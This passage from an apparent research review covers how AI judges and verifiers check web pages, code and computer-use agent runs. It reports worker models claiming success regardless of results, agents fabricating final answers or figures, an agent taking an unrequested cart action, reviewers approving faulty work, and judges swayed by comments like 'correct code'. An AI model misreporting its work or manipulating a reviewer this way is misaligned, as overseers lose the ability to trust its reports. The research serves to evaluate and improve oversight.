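To test the judges, the researchers asked five interface experts to compare pages for 50 of the tasks and choose the one closer to the original, then checked whether the judges' scores led to the same choice. The table shows the average for three judges: Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5 397B and Kimi K2.5.

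| Evidence | Without a rubric | With the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 59.3% | 76.7% |
| Video only | 66.7% | 79.3% |
| Code and video | 64.0% | 86.7% |

Judges that saw only the code could give a high score to a page that came up completely blank. Dai and colleagues don't say how often this happened. It can happen because one error can stop a page from appearing while the rest of the code still describes every heading and image the rubric requires. A judge that watched the recording would see that the page was blank. Similar code can also produce very different pages, depending on a few settings for type and layout.

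Video alone was not enough either, because the judges had trouble seeing small differences between good pages. Adding video to the code and the rubric raised Gemini 3 Flash from 76% to 78%, or one more task out of 50, but it raised Qwen3.5 from 76% to 86% and Kimi K2.5 from 78% to 96%.

The 96% in the paper's abstract is for the best of three judges on 50 tasks, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. Kimi K2.5 also ranked first among the 19 worker models when it was the judge, narrowly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the comparison is with the experts' consensus, it doesn't show how much the five experts disagreed with one another.

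The rubric mattered at least as much as the video. Adding a rubric raised the agreement of judges that saw only code by 17 points, while adding video without a rubric raised it by five. Without a rubric, the judges gave most worker models similarly high scores. A clinic that asks for "a modern booking page" has no rubric, and one that a model writes from that request will contain guesses about what the clinic wants.

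These results seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues, whose judges relied on the code and benefited little from a screenshot. Most of the difference comes from the tasks. Dai and colleagues' experts judged how closely a page matched a video, including its motion, while Li and colleagues' annotators cared most about whether the functions worked. The judges in *WebVR* are also newer, so some of the difference may come from models getting better at reading images.

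During the recording, however, the program only scrolls and moves the pointer, so it never submits a form. A perfect score would show that the booking page looks like the design, but not that anyone can book an appointment. Even on this limited test, the worker models did worst on interaction. As graded by Kimi K2.5, they met about 71% of the criteria for overall style but only about 40% of those for interaction and motion.

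### Is the page easy to use?

Usability is harder to measure because there is rarely a single correct verdict. *UXBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a reviewer's criticism leads to a better page. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each reviewed 41 small websites, such as booking pages, dashboards and chat interfaces. Eleven of the sites imitate real products, and the others follow similar patterns with different text and design.

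The reviewer plans what to test, then uses the site in a browser. If it tries to stop before visiting the planned pages and trying the main controls, the system lists what is missing and makes it continue. The reviewer then writes a report on seven qualities, including clear feedback, recovery from errors and efficient steps. It must link each finding to something that happened while it was using the site. Claude Code repairs the site according to the report, and GPT-5.4 Mini rates the result from 1 to 5.

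The unrepaired sites scored 3.27 on average. Repairs based on GPT-5.4's reports raised this by 0.22 points, the largest gain, and those based on Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.14, the smallest. These gains are small, and they include anything that Claude Code would have improved without a report. The reports helped least with the efficiency of multi-step tasks, the criterion on which the form that asks for a doctor before showing the free days would lose marks. The gain there was at most 0.12 points.

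Six people with experience in design or interface development also rated the repaired sites, without knowing which model had written each report. Their ranking of the eight models correlated with the automated one at 0.635, where 1 is perfect agreement. With only eight models, a correlation of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. GPT-5.4 came first in both rankings, but Kimi K2.5 came second in the automated ranking and sixth in the human one.

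The two rankings could be almost reversed for particular kinds of page. For the four booking sites, GPT-5.4 Nano ranked first and Gemini 3.1 Pro last in the automated ratings, while the people ranked Gemini first and Nano last. Four sites are too few to show which model reviews booking pages best, but the reversal is a reason not to rely on a model's ratings when choosing a usability reviewer.

*UXBench* measures whether a reviewer's criticism is useful. It doesn't show whether the reviewer would have accepted the site as it was, so it gives no false acceptance rate. A reviewer could also report three real problems, miss the worst one and still score well.

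#### Which suggestions are worth following?

A team may ask a model to judge which suggestions in a usability report to act on. Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such a judge in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 played different kinds of customer on the websites of British banks and fashion shops, and a model turned its experience into suggestions. The judge then assessed whether each suggestion would improve the visit by more than a trivial amount.

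Three annotators with experience in engineering teams labelled 43 of the suggestions after watching the recordings and looking at the websites. Their Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was only 0.38 when they worked separately, but rose to 0.72 after a discussion in which they changed nine labels. More than half of their disagreements were about medium-priority suggestions, where they found it hard to say how much improvement was enough. Even 0.38 is higher than the 0.22 to 0.31 that Chowdhury and colleagues cite for human critics of interface designs.

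GPT-5.4 was too generous at first, accepting 43% of the suggestions that people considered useless. Its kappa with the majority of the annotators was 0.40. This rose to 0.48 when the researchers told it to be very harsh and to say no unless it expected that three human annotators would say yes. GPT-5.5, which came out after the first experiments, reached 0.59.

Chowdhury and colleagues compare these figures with the annotators' agreement of 0.72 and conclude that GPT-5.5 reaches 82% of human agreement. That comparison is hard to interpret because the annotators reached 0.72 only after talking to each other, which the judge couldn't do. Before the discussion, they agreed with each other less than GPT-5.5 later agreed with their majority, although majority labels are easier to match than one person's. With 43 suggestions, each of the judge's kappas has a margin of error of about 0.25 either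 way, so the improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 could be chance.

GPT-5.5 also judged much more leniently than GPT-5.4, rating 64% of the same 255 suggestions useful compared with 45%. Both ranked the three methods of producing suggestions in the same order, so either model could be used to compare methods. But a team that replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 would accept over 40% more suggestions from the same set.

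#### Opinions and behaviour

Ordinary people's ratings of appearance and ease of use are another standard for checking models' judgments. *MLLM as a UI Judge* (Luera, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) collected such ratings for 30 interfaces on a crowdsourcing platform and compared them with ratings from GPT-4o, Claude and Llama models. The models came close to people on some qualities and differed on others. The paper proposes using models to narrow down early designs before testing with users, which is much less risky than using them to approve a finished page.

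General-purpose models also have room to improve on questions about screenshots. *Reasoning for Mobile User Experience with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) introduces a separate test, also called UXBench, with 2,000 questions about interface images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 65.5% correctly, and a small open model that the researchers trained for such questions answered 79.6% correctly. Specialized training can evidently make up for a large difference in size on this test, but screenshots don't show what happens after the first click.

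*Do MLLMs Capture How Interfaces Guide User Behavior?* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests models against user behaviour instead of opinions. Its 300 pairs of interface images come from A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different visitors and counts how many take a desired action, such as buying something. The model has to predict which version won and explain why. This avoids the disagreement between experts, but it only covers how well a page gets visitors to take that action. A booking page can win an A/B test because more visitors press the button, even if some of them then have to phone the clinic to correct the appointment.

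## Why do AI reviewers miss defects that a person would notice?

An AI reviewer may read all the code behind a clinic's booking form and accept it even though two patients can book the same slot, a defect that a receptionist trying out the form might soon notice. Researchers have looked for the causes of such misses by changing one part of a review at a time, such as the question, the comments in the code or the kind of fault. Their experiments support four explanations, some much better than others. Screenshots add another difficulty because a model may miss a small fault in an image.

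### The question doesn't lead to the defect

AI reviewers often get an open question, such as whether the code raises any concerns. Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, a self-published article from March 2026, compares open questions with questions about a specific danger. Five models wrote code for ten common tasks and then reviewed their own work in the same session. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and there were more than 3,700 trials, according to the author's version on X (KatanaLarp, 2026).

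When asked an open-ended question, the models caught 13% of the critical failures that appear only once the code is in use. They diagnosed the failure every time when asked what would happen in the situation that causes it.

One of the tasks was a program that runs jobs on a schedule, which the clinic might use to send appointment reminders. Busy websites often run two copies of such a program on separate servers. Each copy then sends every reminder, so patients get each one twice. In open reviews, four of the five models never mentioned this problem, and the fifth mentioned it in 8% of cases. When asked about running two copies, all five explained the problem. They had written a lock to prevent conflicts, but it worked only within a single copy.

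The models were much better at finding faults in the code itself, and each missed different things. Claude Opus 4.6 caught a problem with simultaneous access to data in 99% of its reviews. It caught only 4% of the cases in which many clients would retry a failed request at the same moment, while Codex 5.3 caught 63% of them.

AI reviewers can also miss a defect because they misread the code. In one case, the model misread a line and praised a function for reading database rows one at a time, when the function actually loaded the whole table into memory.

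The jump from 13% to 100% also overstates what better questions can do. "What happens when two copies run at once?" already gives part of the diagnosis, so the perfect score shows that the models can explain a danger once somebody has named it. The article reports no trials on sound code, where the same question might produce false alarms. The models were also reviewing their own code, so a separate reviewer might have done better with the open question.

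Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *VIBEPASS*, ran a more controlled experiment with a weaker hint. They gave 12 models 173 faulty programs, each written by a model, that passed some of the official tests. The models wrote a test that exposed the bug for 61.3% of the programs when they were told that there was a bug, and for 49.9% when they first had to decide whether there was one.

The difference was under five points for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the models accepted 28.6% of the faulty programs when nobody told them about the bug. When the researchers told the models that the programs they had accepted were faulty, the models could expose the bug in only about a third of those programs. A general warning therefore helps models find some of the defects they missed, but for most of these defects they also need to know where the bug is.

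Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the question matters, though only the self-published one found an enormous effect. Its author recommends asking what would break the program in its actual setting, and cites Steve McConnell's claim in his handbook *Code Complete* that reviewers find more defects when each takes a particular perspective. For the booking form, one review could take the perspective of a patient with a phone, and another that of a receptionist with two callers on the line. But Vagabond Research concedes that a developer who knows which question to ask would probably have seen the fault anyway.

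### Missing things leave nothing to read

The booking form allows double bookings because it lacks a check, though every line it does contain may be correct. A reviewer that reads the code from top to bottom never reaches a line that contains the fault.

The way language models process text may make this harder for them than for people. A model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a query, a key and a value for each one. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens it can see, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it takes in. The weight that token i gives to token j is

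weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here q is a query, k is a key, d is the number of entries in each, and the sum covers all the tokens that token i can attend to. The weights add up to 1 and all go to tokens that are present. A missing check has no key, so no query can match it.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, proposed this as the reason why models overlook omissions. They took poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub, removed about a tenth of the lines or numbers, and showed 14 models both the original and the shortened version. The models had to list what was missing. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of the listed items that really were missing) with recall (the share of the missing items that the model listed):

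F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model at finding missing lines, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2%. No model scored above 40% on code changes, the hardest material. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code changes. Scores fell when fewer lines were missing, so a single omission may be even harder to find.

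A simple program that compares two files would have found every missing line. The models, which date from 2024 and 2025, had everything they needed and still did far worse with removed lines than with added ones, so the experiment isolates this weakness.

Fu and colleagues tested their explanation by putting a visible marker wherever they had removed something, and scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits the idea that models need something to attend to. But the marker also shows where to look, which would help any reader, so the experiment doesn't prove that the attention mechanism causes models to miss omissions.

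#### Newer evidence from medical notes

Omissions are also a practical problem in medicine, where AI systems draft notes from recorded consultations. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model judge that reads both the transcript and the note can catch omissions. They built 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a sound note and a copy of it with one error. In 298 pairs the copy left out a fact, such as a drug allergy, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered statement.

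The researchers tested eight versions of the judge, all based on the same GPT model with reasoning switched off. The versions differed in whether the judge had to look for missing information, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it judged once or eight times. The researchers measured how often each version rated the faulty note below the sound one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Two of the versions showed the same gap when repeated with a Gemini model.

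In an acceptance check, the reviewer sees one note at a time, without a defect-free copy to compare it with. The table shows two of the eight versions and the two methods that worked best.

| Method | Notes with an omission rejected | Sound notes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 10, average of eight runs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes or no, eight runs | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List the facts in the transcript, then check each one in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
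| List and check the facts within one long prompt, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Asking for a verdict instead of a score made the judge reject far more notes, both with and without omissions. New wording, more votes and automatic rewriting of the prompt also failed to produce a usable check. The two successful methods ask about particular facts that the judge can look for in the note, instead of asking "Is anything missing?" The better one still misses nearly two thirds of the omissions. Both usually fail when a fact is left out of one part of the note but mentioned in another. The researchers chose both rejection rules after seeing results, so the rates may make the methods look somewhat better than they are.

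People miss omissions too, but perhaps no more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison is only rough.

#### Where does the list come from?

Listing the facts works for medical notes because the transcript contains every fact the note should record. A software request rarely states every requirement, so a list drawn from it may omit the one that the booking form fails to meet.

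*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested a similar task, in which models reviewed lists of acceptable answers and had to add any that were missing. When two answers were missing, the models found them only 10% to 15% of the time, yet they proposed about one unnecessary addition for each complete list. GPT-5.1 looked better than small open models at first, but the paper attributes the difference to a greater willingness to add answers rather than a better ability to find the missing ones.

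The evidence that models overlook omissions more than visible errors is strong, since it covers several kinds of material and models from 2025 and 2026. The size of the gap for software is less certain, because only the experiment by Fu and colleagues included code changes, and the models in it could compare the shortened version with the original.

### The reviewer relies on the worker's account

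A code reviewer reads the comments as well as the executable code. Comments are part of the worker's account of its work and don't affect what the program does. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much comments affect the reviewer's verdict. The researchers took 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one wrong human solution to each, and removed all existing comments. They then made small changes that didn't affect the program's behaviour, such as adding a comment with the words "correct code".

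The judge saw the task and one program and had to accept or reject the program. The table gives the results for Python, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Judge | Wrong programs accepted, without → with the comment | Correct programs accepted, without → with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% → 49.0% | 84.7% → 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% → 48.2% | 79.7% → 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% → 34.7% | 64.2% → 82.8% |
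| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% → 41.9% | 49.0% → 83.3% |

A two-word comment raised the judges' false acceptance rate by 12 to 25 points. It mainly lowered their threshold for acceptance, since they also accepted more correct programs. Balanced accuracy therefore hardly fell, and it rose for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama.

Other comments led to more rejections. When a comment described a different task from the one the program performed, GPT-4o accepted 60.5% of the correct Python programs instead of 84.7%. A comment saying the author was a beginner also raised rejections by about six points on average. Claims of expertise had little effect.

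The judges even responded to changes that contain no claim. Long, random variable names and padding usually made them more lenient. Adding eight functions that the program never used raised the share of wrong Python programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted from 36.5% to 53%.

Telling the judge to write test cases before its verdict helped only a little. The "correct code" comment then raised Gemini's acceptance of wrong programs by 6.7 points instead of 11.7. But the instruction also made the judge worse overall, because it rejected many more correct programs, even those without comments.

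This is solid evidence about the judges that Moon and colleagues tested, since the code's behaviour stayed the same and the effect appeared in all five languages. But those judges are models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be harder to sway. The researchers also didn't test comments that accurately describe what the user asked for, such as "Prevents double bookings", above code that doesn't do it. That may be the kind of comment a worker model is most likely to write. Judges can also give higher scores when someone deliberately tries to deceive them, according to research cited in *ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026).

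#### How much is the worker's account worth?

A statement is useful evidence only if the worker is much more likely to make it about good work than about bad work. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the work is good) / P(evidence if the work is bad)

Suppose 92.5% of booking forms save their bookings, and the worker model reports success for 99% of the forms that do and 95% of those that don't. A success report is then 1.04 times as likely for a working form as for a broken one, so it should raise the reviewer's estimate that the form works from 92.5% to only 92.8%. Now suppose the reviewer submits a test booking and looks for it in the database. If it would find the booking with 99% of working forms and 1% of broken ones, finding it is 99 times as likely with a working form and should raise the estimate to 99.9%.

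These numbers are invented, but there is reason to think that worker models often report success whatever the result. The engineer who built Anthropic's application reviewer found that agents tended to praise their own work confidently even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test could check their claims.

The worker's account is still useful for deciding what to check. If the worker claims that the form prevents double bookings, the reviewer can try to make two bookings for the same slot. Deleting the comments would keep them from swaying the verdict, but it would also hide false claims, which in the study by Dasu and colleagues were sometimes the only thing wrong with the code.

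### The reviewer finds the fault and excuses it

In the cases so far, the reviewer never notices the defect, but early versions of Anthropic's application reviewer noticed faults and approved the work anyway. The engineer also saw them test superficially and miss less obvious bugs.

The engineer first tried to fix this by separating the reviewer from the worker. The reviewer was still lenient, because it too was a language model and tended to rate another model's output generously. But making a separate reviewer sceptical was much easier than making the worker critical of its own work. The engineer rewrote the design reviewer's instructions and gave it scored examples with detailed explanations. These examples brought its judgment closer to the engineer's and kept its standards steadier from round to round.

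A later version, built with Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed a music program only after the worker finished building it. The program looked impressive, but the reviewer reported that users couldn't move audio clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the record button changed its appearance but didn't record anything. Such faults are easy to excuse in a program that otherwise looks complete, so the tuning seems to have worked at least partly. The engineer concluded that a reviewer was worth its cost for tasks the worker couldn't do reliably alone, but unnecessary for easier ones.

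This explanation has the weakest evidence of the four. The engineer changed several things at once and reported no error rates. In Jin and Chen's experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash also accepted programs while describing a defect in them, which confirms that the failure happens but doesn't show how often it happens with current models.

Rejecting work for any fault would prevent excuses, but it would also reject work whose faults are minor. Fox and colleagues tried a simple judge that listed about 62 facts per consultation and rejected any note that didn't fully cover them all. It rejected 98.7% of the sound notes, because no doctor writes everything down. Their better method graded the importance of each fact before the judge looked at the note. The written agreement between Anthropic's worker and reviewer served a similar purpose, because it defined "done" before the work began. For the booking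 form, a team could decide in advance that a double booking always means rejection but an uneven margin doesn't. Deciding this in advance leaves the reviewer less room to make excuses, though neither source measured whether it reduces them.

### Small faults in screenshots

AI reviewers miss some visual defects because they never see the rendered page. For example, judges that scored pages from the pages' code gave high scores to blank ones. Reviewers also miss defects that are visible in the screenshots they are given.

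Sun and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with current models. They created each fault with a single change to the code of a phone page, so they knew which element was wrong. General faults included overlapping elements, text that ran off the screen and missing images. Style faults made one element inconsistent with the rest of the page, for example by giving a button sharp corners when the others were rounded. The main test had 2,158 faulty screenshots and 607 clean ones.

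The judge saw only the screenshot and had to draw a box around anything wrong. A fault counted as found if the judge's box and the correct box overlapped enough:

area covered by both boxes / area covered by either box ≥ 0.5

| Judge | General faults found | Style faults found | Clean real pages flagged | Clean generated pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38% | 41% | 18% | 18% |
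| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45% | 32% | 38% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 49% | 62% | 82% |
| ProofJudge | 59% | 25% | 2% | 9% |

The first three are general-purpose models, and none found even half of either kind of fault. Claude Opus 5.5 found the most, but it also flagged most of the clean pages. ProofJudge is a small open model that the researchers trained for this task.

The models were much better at finding large faults than small ones. In a separate test of text layout, the three general-purpose models found 86% to 100% of the words broken in the middle. Gemini 4 Argon found only 17% of the labels whose letters touched, and GPT-6.1 Sol found 27%. When the letters were only slightly too close, those figures fell to 3% and 9%. Claude Opus 5.5 found 73% of the labels with touching letters, but it also flagged 80% of the clean pages in that test.

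The requirement to draw an accurate box makes these results look worse than they would in an acceptance check, which only has to reject the page. Sun and colleagues tested whether models accepted or rejected whole screens, using 600 real Android screenshots, half of them with display problems such as overlapping text or missing images. With conspicuous faults like these, the main problem is false alarms. Gemini 4 Argon rejected 96% of the faulty screens and 28% of the normal ones. GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all of the faulty screens but also 63% of the normal ones.

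One of the researchers checked 481 items and found 85 wrong labels, but leaving these out hardly changed the scores. The paper describes the defects as ones that designers see at a glance, but it includes no test of designers, so the gap between models and people remains unmeasured.

Weak visual perception is only part of the cause. As with the programs that had hidden bugs, the leading models knew more than they applied when they had to search for defects on their own. They correctly answered nearly all of 31 general design questions asked in words, and when a red box marked the faulty element, they named the defect in 41 to 59 of 70 cases.

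ProofJudge's results support the same conclusion. The researchers trained only the part of the model that processes language and left the part that turns images into input unchanged. Before training, the model found 21% of the general faults and flagged more than 80% of the clean pages. Afterwards, it found 59% and flagged less than 10%. The input must therefore have contained enough detail to reveal many of the faults that the untrained model missed. The results don't show this for touching letters, because the model found only 5% of them even after training.

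Some visual faults are easier to find in a page's code than in a screenshot. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the code and a screenshot for each of 85 pages with one small style fault, and asked it to fix whatever didn't match the rest of the page. It repaired 95% of the faults, though it also altered 12% of 40 clean pages. When it was limited to fixing what Gemini 4 Argon reported from the screenshot, it repaired only 55%. A slightly sharper corner is easy to overlook in a screenshot, but in the code it appears as a radius of 9 pixels where the other elements have 28.

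## How can a reviewer be made to use the full record of a task?

An agent's record of a computer task can include dozens of screenshots, and the decisive one may show a message that appeared only briefly. Suppose a patient asks an agent to book the earliest free appointment on a clinic's website. The agent chooses a slot and presses "Book now", and a message briefly appears saying that somebody else has just taken the slot. The agent overlooks the message, opens the page with directions to the clinic, and reports that it has booked the appointment. Only one of the 47 screenshots shows the failure.

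A reviewer that reads only the last five screenshots sees a map, and a reviewer that trusts the final message accepts the run. The full set of 47 screenshots includes the evidence, but the reviewer still has to notice one short message among many ordinary pages.

### What do the judges read?

The WebVoyager judge (2024) and WebJudge (2025) each come with a set of web tasks for testing agents. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues compare both judges with the Universal Verifier, which they built at Microsoft and published in April 2026.

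| Judge and original model | Screenshots | Record of actions | Final answer | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | All, or by default the last 30 of a longer run | No | Yes | No |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | Those most relevant to the task | Yes | No | No |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | Those most relevant to each criterion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

WebJudge doesn't show the judge the agent's final answer, because agents sometimes make things up in it. This keeps the judge from being misled by a false claim that an appointment is booked, for example. But if a patient had asked the agent what a consultation costs, the final answer would be the work under review, and a judge that never sees it can hardly tell whether the price is right.

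Both older judges did well in early tests. The WebVoyager judge, then running on GPT-4V, agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks, with a kappa of 0.70. In a later comparison, WebJudge's agreement with people was 85.7% and the WebVoyager judge's was 78.7%.

### How the Universal Verifier works

The Universal Verifier splits the review into many calls to a model:

1. It writes a rubric from the request alone, without seeing the trajectory. For the appointment, the criteria might be that the agent found the earliest free slot, entered the patient's details and received a confirmation.
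2. It marks the rubric using only the text record of the agent's actions.
3. It scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
4. For each criterion, it keeps the most relevant screenshots, for example up to five. In a tie it prefers the later one, because the page may have changed.
5. It extracts what each of these screenshots shows about the criterion.
6. It marks the rubric again with this evidence. Where a screenshot contradicts the agent's claim, the screenshot takes precedence.
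7. It looks for side effects that the user didn't request.
8. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Finally, it names the type of each failure and the step where it happened. The designers separated writing the rubric from marking it because an early version that did both in one call tended to choose criteria that matched what the agent had done.

In the appointment example, the message about the taken slot bears directly on the confirmation criterion, so it should reach the fifth step even if the agent took 30 more screenshots afterwards. This depends on the relevance scores, since the later steps can't recover a screenshot that the fourth step drops.

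Marking the rubric twice helps to expose false claims. In one run, an agent reporting on the performance of an image-captioning model claimed an improvement of 6.2%, but the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. In another, the user wanted to compare delivery times for a car part, and the agent put the part in the shopping cart. No rubric can list every such side effect in advance, so the verifier searches for them separately.

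This process takes many model calls. Reviewing a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 calls, 47 of them to score the screenshots for relevance. Most of the calls can run at the same time, and a smaller model can do the scoring.

#### Good execution and a good result

The verifier returns two results, because an agent can do everything right and still fail. If the clinic's site demands a password that the patient never supplied, the agent can only report the obstacle. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

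process score = points earned ÷ points available on the criteria that apply

The outcome is a separate yes or no, and here it is no because the patient has no appointment. An acceptance check needs the outcome. The process score is more useful for finding out whether the agent or the website caused the failure.

When a request contains an "if", the verifier counts only the criteria that apply. One user asked for the price of a window seat on direct flights from Singapore to Langkawi on given dates, or to be told if there were no such flights. The agent earned 10 of 13 points, losing three of the four for the price. Had there been no direct flights, the verifier would have removed those four points from the total, and the agent could have earned 9 out of 9.

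### Two faults in rubrics

Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics alone accounted for about half of the verifier's improvement during development. The old rubrics often included invented criteria, which the user never stated and the task didn't need. For example, one user asked for a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and for songs by its performers on Spotify. The old rubric also gave points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent lost all three points and failed with 5 out of 9, but without the invented criteria it passed with 5 out of 6.

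Removing invented criteria explains only part of some improvements. In another example, the agent had to find the cheapest well-rated hotel in Jakarta and the nearest coffee shop. Its score rose from 2 out of 8 to 9 out of 9. The two invented criteria accounted for four of the six lost points, so removing them would have raised the old score only to 2 out of 4. The agent also got full marks for finding the right hotel under the new rubric, after getting none under the old one.

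An error on one criterion can also lead to penalties on later ones. A user wanted the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is one letter longer, and then looked up Timberlake's net worth correctly. A rubric whose criteria depend on each other deducts points for both the name and the net worth, while the new rubric deducts points only once. This makes the process score fairer, but the outcome must still count as a failure because the user gets the wrong person's net worth.

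### How often is it wrong?

The researchers tested the three judges on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model that operates a web browser. The researchers' own experts labelled the 140 runs in the first set. People hired through Browserbase, a company that provides browsers for AI agents, labelled the 106 in the second. The table includes versions of the older judges that use the Universal Verifier's model instead of their original ones.

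| Judge and model | Failures accepted (140 runs) | Successes rejected (140 runs) | Failures accepted (106 runs) | Successes rejected (106 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

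The Universal Verifier has by far the lowest false acceptance rate on both sets. The 8% is probably the better guide to new tasks, because the other figure comes from the 140 runs that the researchers spent three weeks tuning the verifier on. Both figures come from runs by one fairly weak worker model, so they may not hold for a stronger one.

When an agent usually fails, a verifier that accepts only 8% of failed runs can still let many failures through. The published rates imply that only about 17 of the 106 runs succeeded. The verifier accepted about 12 of these and about seven of the 89 failures, so more than a third of the runs it accepted were failures. For the original WebVoyager judge, the share was nearly four fifths.

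#### The price of caution

The low false acceptance rate came with a high false rejection rate, since the verifier rejected about a third of the real successes in both sets. A wrong rejection can do more harm in computer-use tasks than in coding. If the verifier rejects a booking that went through and the agent tries again, the patient may end up with two appointments.

The verifier rejected some outputs over minor faults. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 revise the verifier's instructions, starting from the best human-written version. Claude added a question about whether a reasonable user would call the output useful and a list of minor faults to ignore, which corrected more than ten wrong rejections. Small gains like this are hard to measure, though, because kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 across repeated runs of the same instructions.

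A verifier that must give a yes-or-no verdict has to do so even when the screenshots don't settle a requirement. *VeriCUA* (2026) can inspect some machines directly, but it abstains when it has only a recording and the recording contains no evidence.

The strictness also affects published scores. On 594 WebVoyager tasks, Fara-7B's success rate was 74.6% according to the benchmark's own judge and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. Correcting the verifier's figure with the earlier formula, using its error rates from either labelled set, suggests that Fara-7B succeeded on about half the tasks. If those error rates carry over to these tasks, the benchmark's judge was far too generous and the verifier somewhat too harsh.

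#### Did the method or the model make the difference?

Rosset and colleagues attribute the Universal Verifier's performance to its design, because a stronger model improved the older judges only modestly. On the 140 runs, using GPT-5.2 cut the WebVoyager judge's false acceptance rate from 45% to 10% but raised the share of successes it rejected from 24% to 44%. WebJudge's kappa fell from 0.44 to 0.33. On the 106 runs, however, the WebVoyager judge's balanced accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, close to the Universal Verifier's 80.5%.

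The researchers also tested their method with other models on the 140 runs. With GPT-4o, the verifier accepted 36% of the failures, compared with 45% for the WebVoyager judge on the same model. With GPT-5.2, it accepted none in that test. The method helps, but it needed a strong model to bring false acceptances close to zero. GPT-5 may offer a better balance for many uses, since it accepted 5% of the failures and rejected 21% of the successes.

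### Does it agree with people as well as people agree with each other?

Rosset and colleagues claim that it does. On the 106 runs, the verifier's verdicts had a kappa of 0.58 with the human labels, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between two people who labelled the same runs. Because the sample has so few successes, the verifier's kappa has a margin of error of about 0.2.

The way the researchers collected the labels is a bigger problem. Annotators first judged each run without seeing the verifier's marks. They then read its verdict and reasons and said whether they agreed. The 0.58 is based on the labels after this second stage. The table compares the two stages for one set of verdicts, with counts calculated from the published rates.

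| | Before reading the verdict | After reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that people called successes | 29 | 17 |
| Successes that the verifier rejected | 18 (62%) | 6 (35%) |
| Failures that the verifier accepted | 4 | 4 |
| Kappa between the verifier and people | 0.39 | 0.63 |

The verifier's verdicts were the same in both columns, so agreement rose only because the annotators changed their judgments. After seeing the verifier's reasons, they changed 34 of their outcome judgments (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure, in line with the verifier's verdicts. Before they saw those reasons, the verifier agreed with them clearly less than they agreed with each other.

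Some evidence suggests that the annotators had missed real failures. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set all the right filters, and the annotator called the run a success, but the verifier identified a cheaper car in the filtered results, visible in the screenshot. In another run, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user.

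Other changes are harder to interpret. An agent described the services at several UPS pick-up points, and the annotator found the description plausible. After reading the verifier's reasons, the annotator saw that no screenshot showed those services and changed the verdict. The services may still exist, so the annotator adopted the verifier's stricter standard of evidence, which isn't quite the same as correcting a mistake.

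Persuasion could also explain part of the shift, because people often go along with a confident, detailed explanation. The researchers could have separated the two causes by showing some annotators a wrong verdict with equally detailed reasons, or by asking some to look again without any verdict. They also used the same labels to grade the WebVoyager judge and WebJudge on the 106 runs, which gives the Universal Verifier an advantage in that comparison.

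### Doubts about an earlier set of labels

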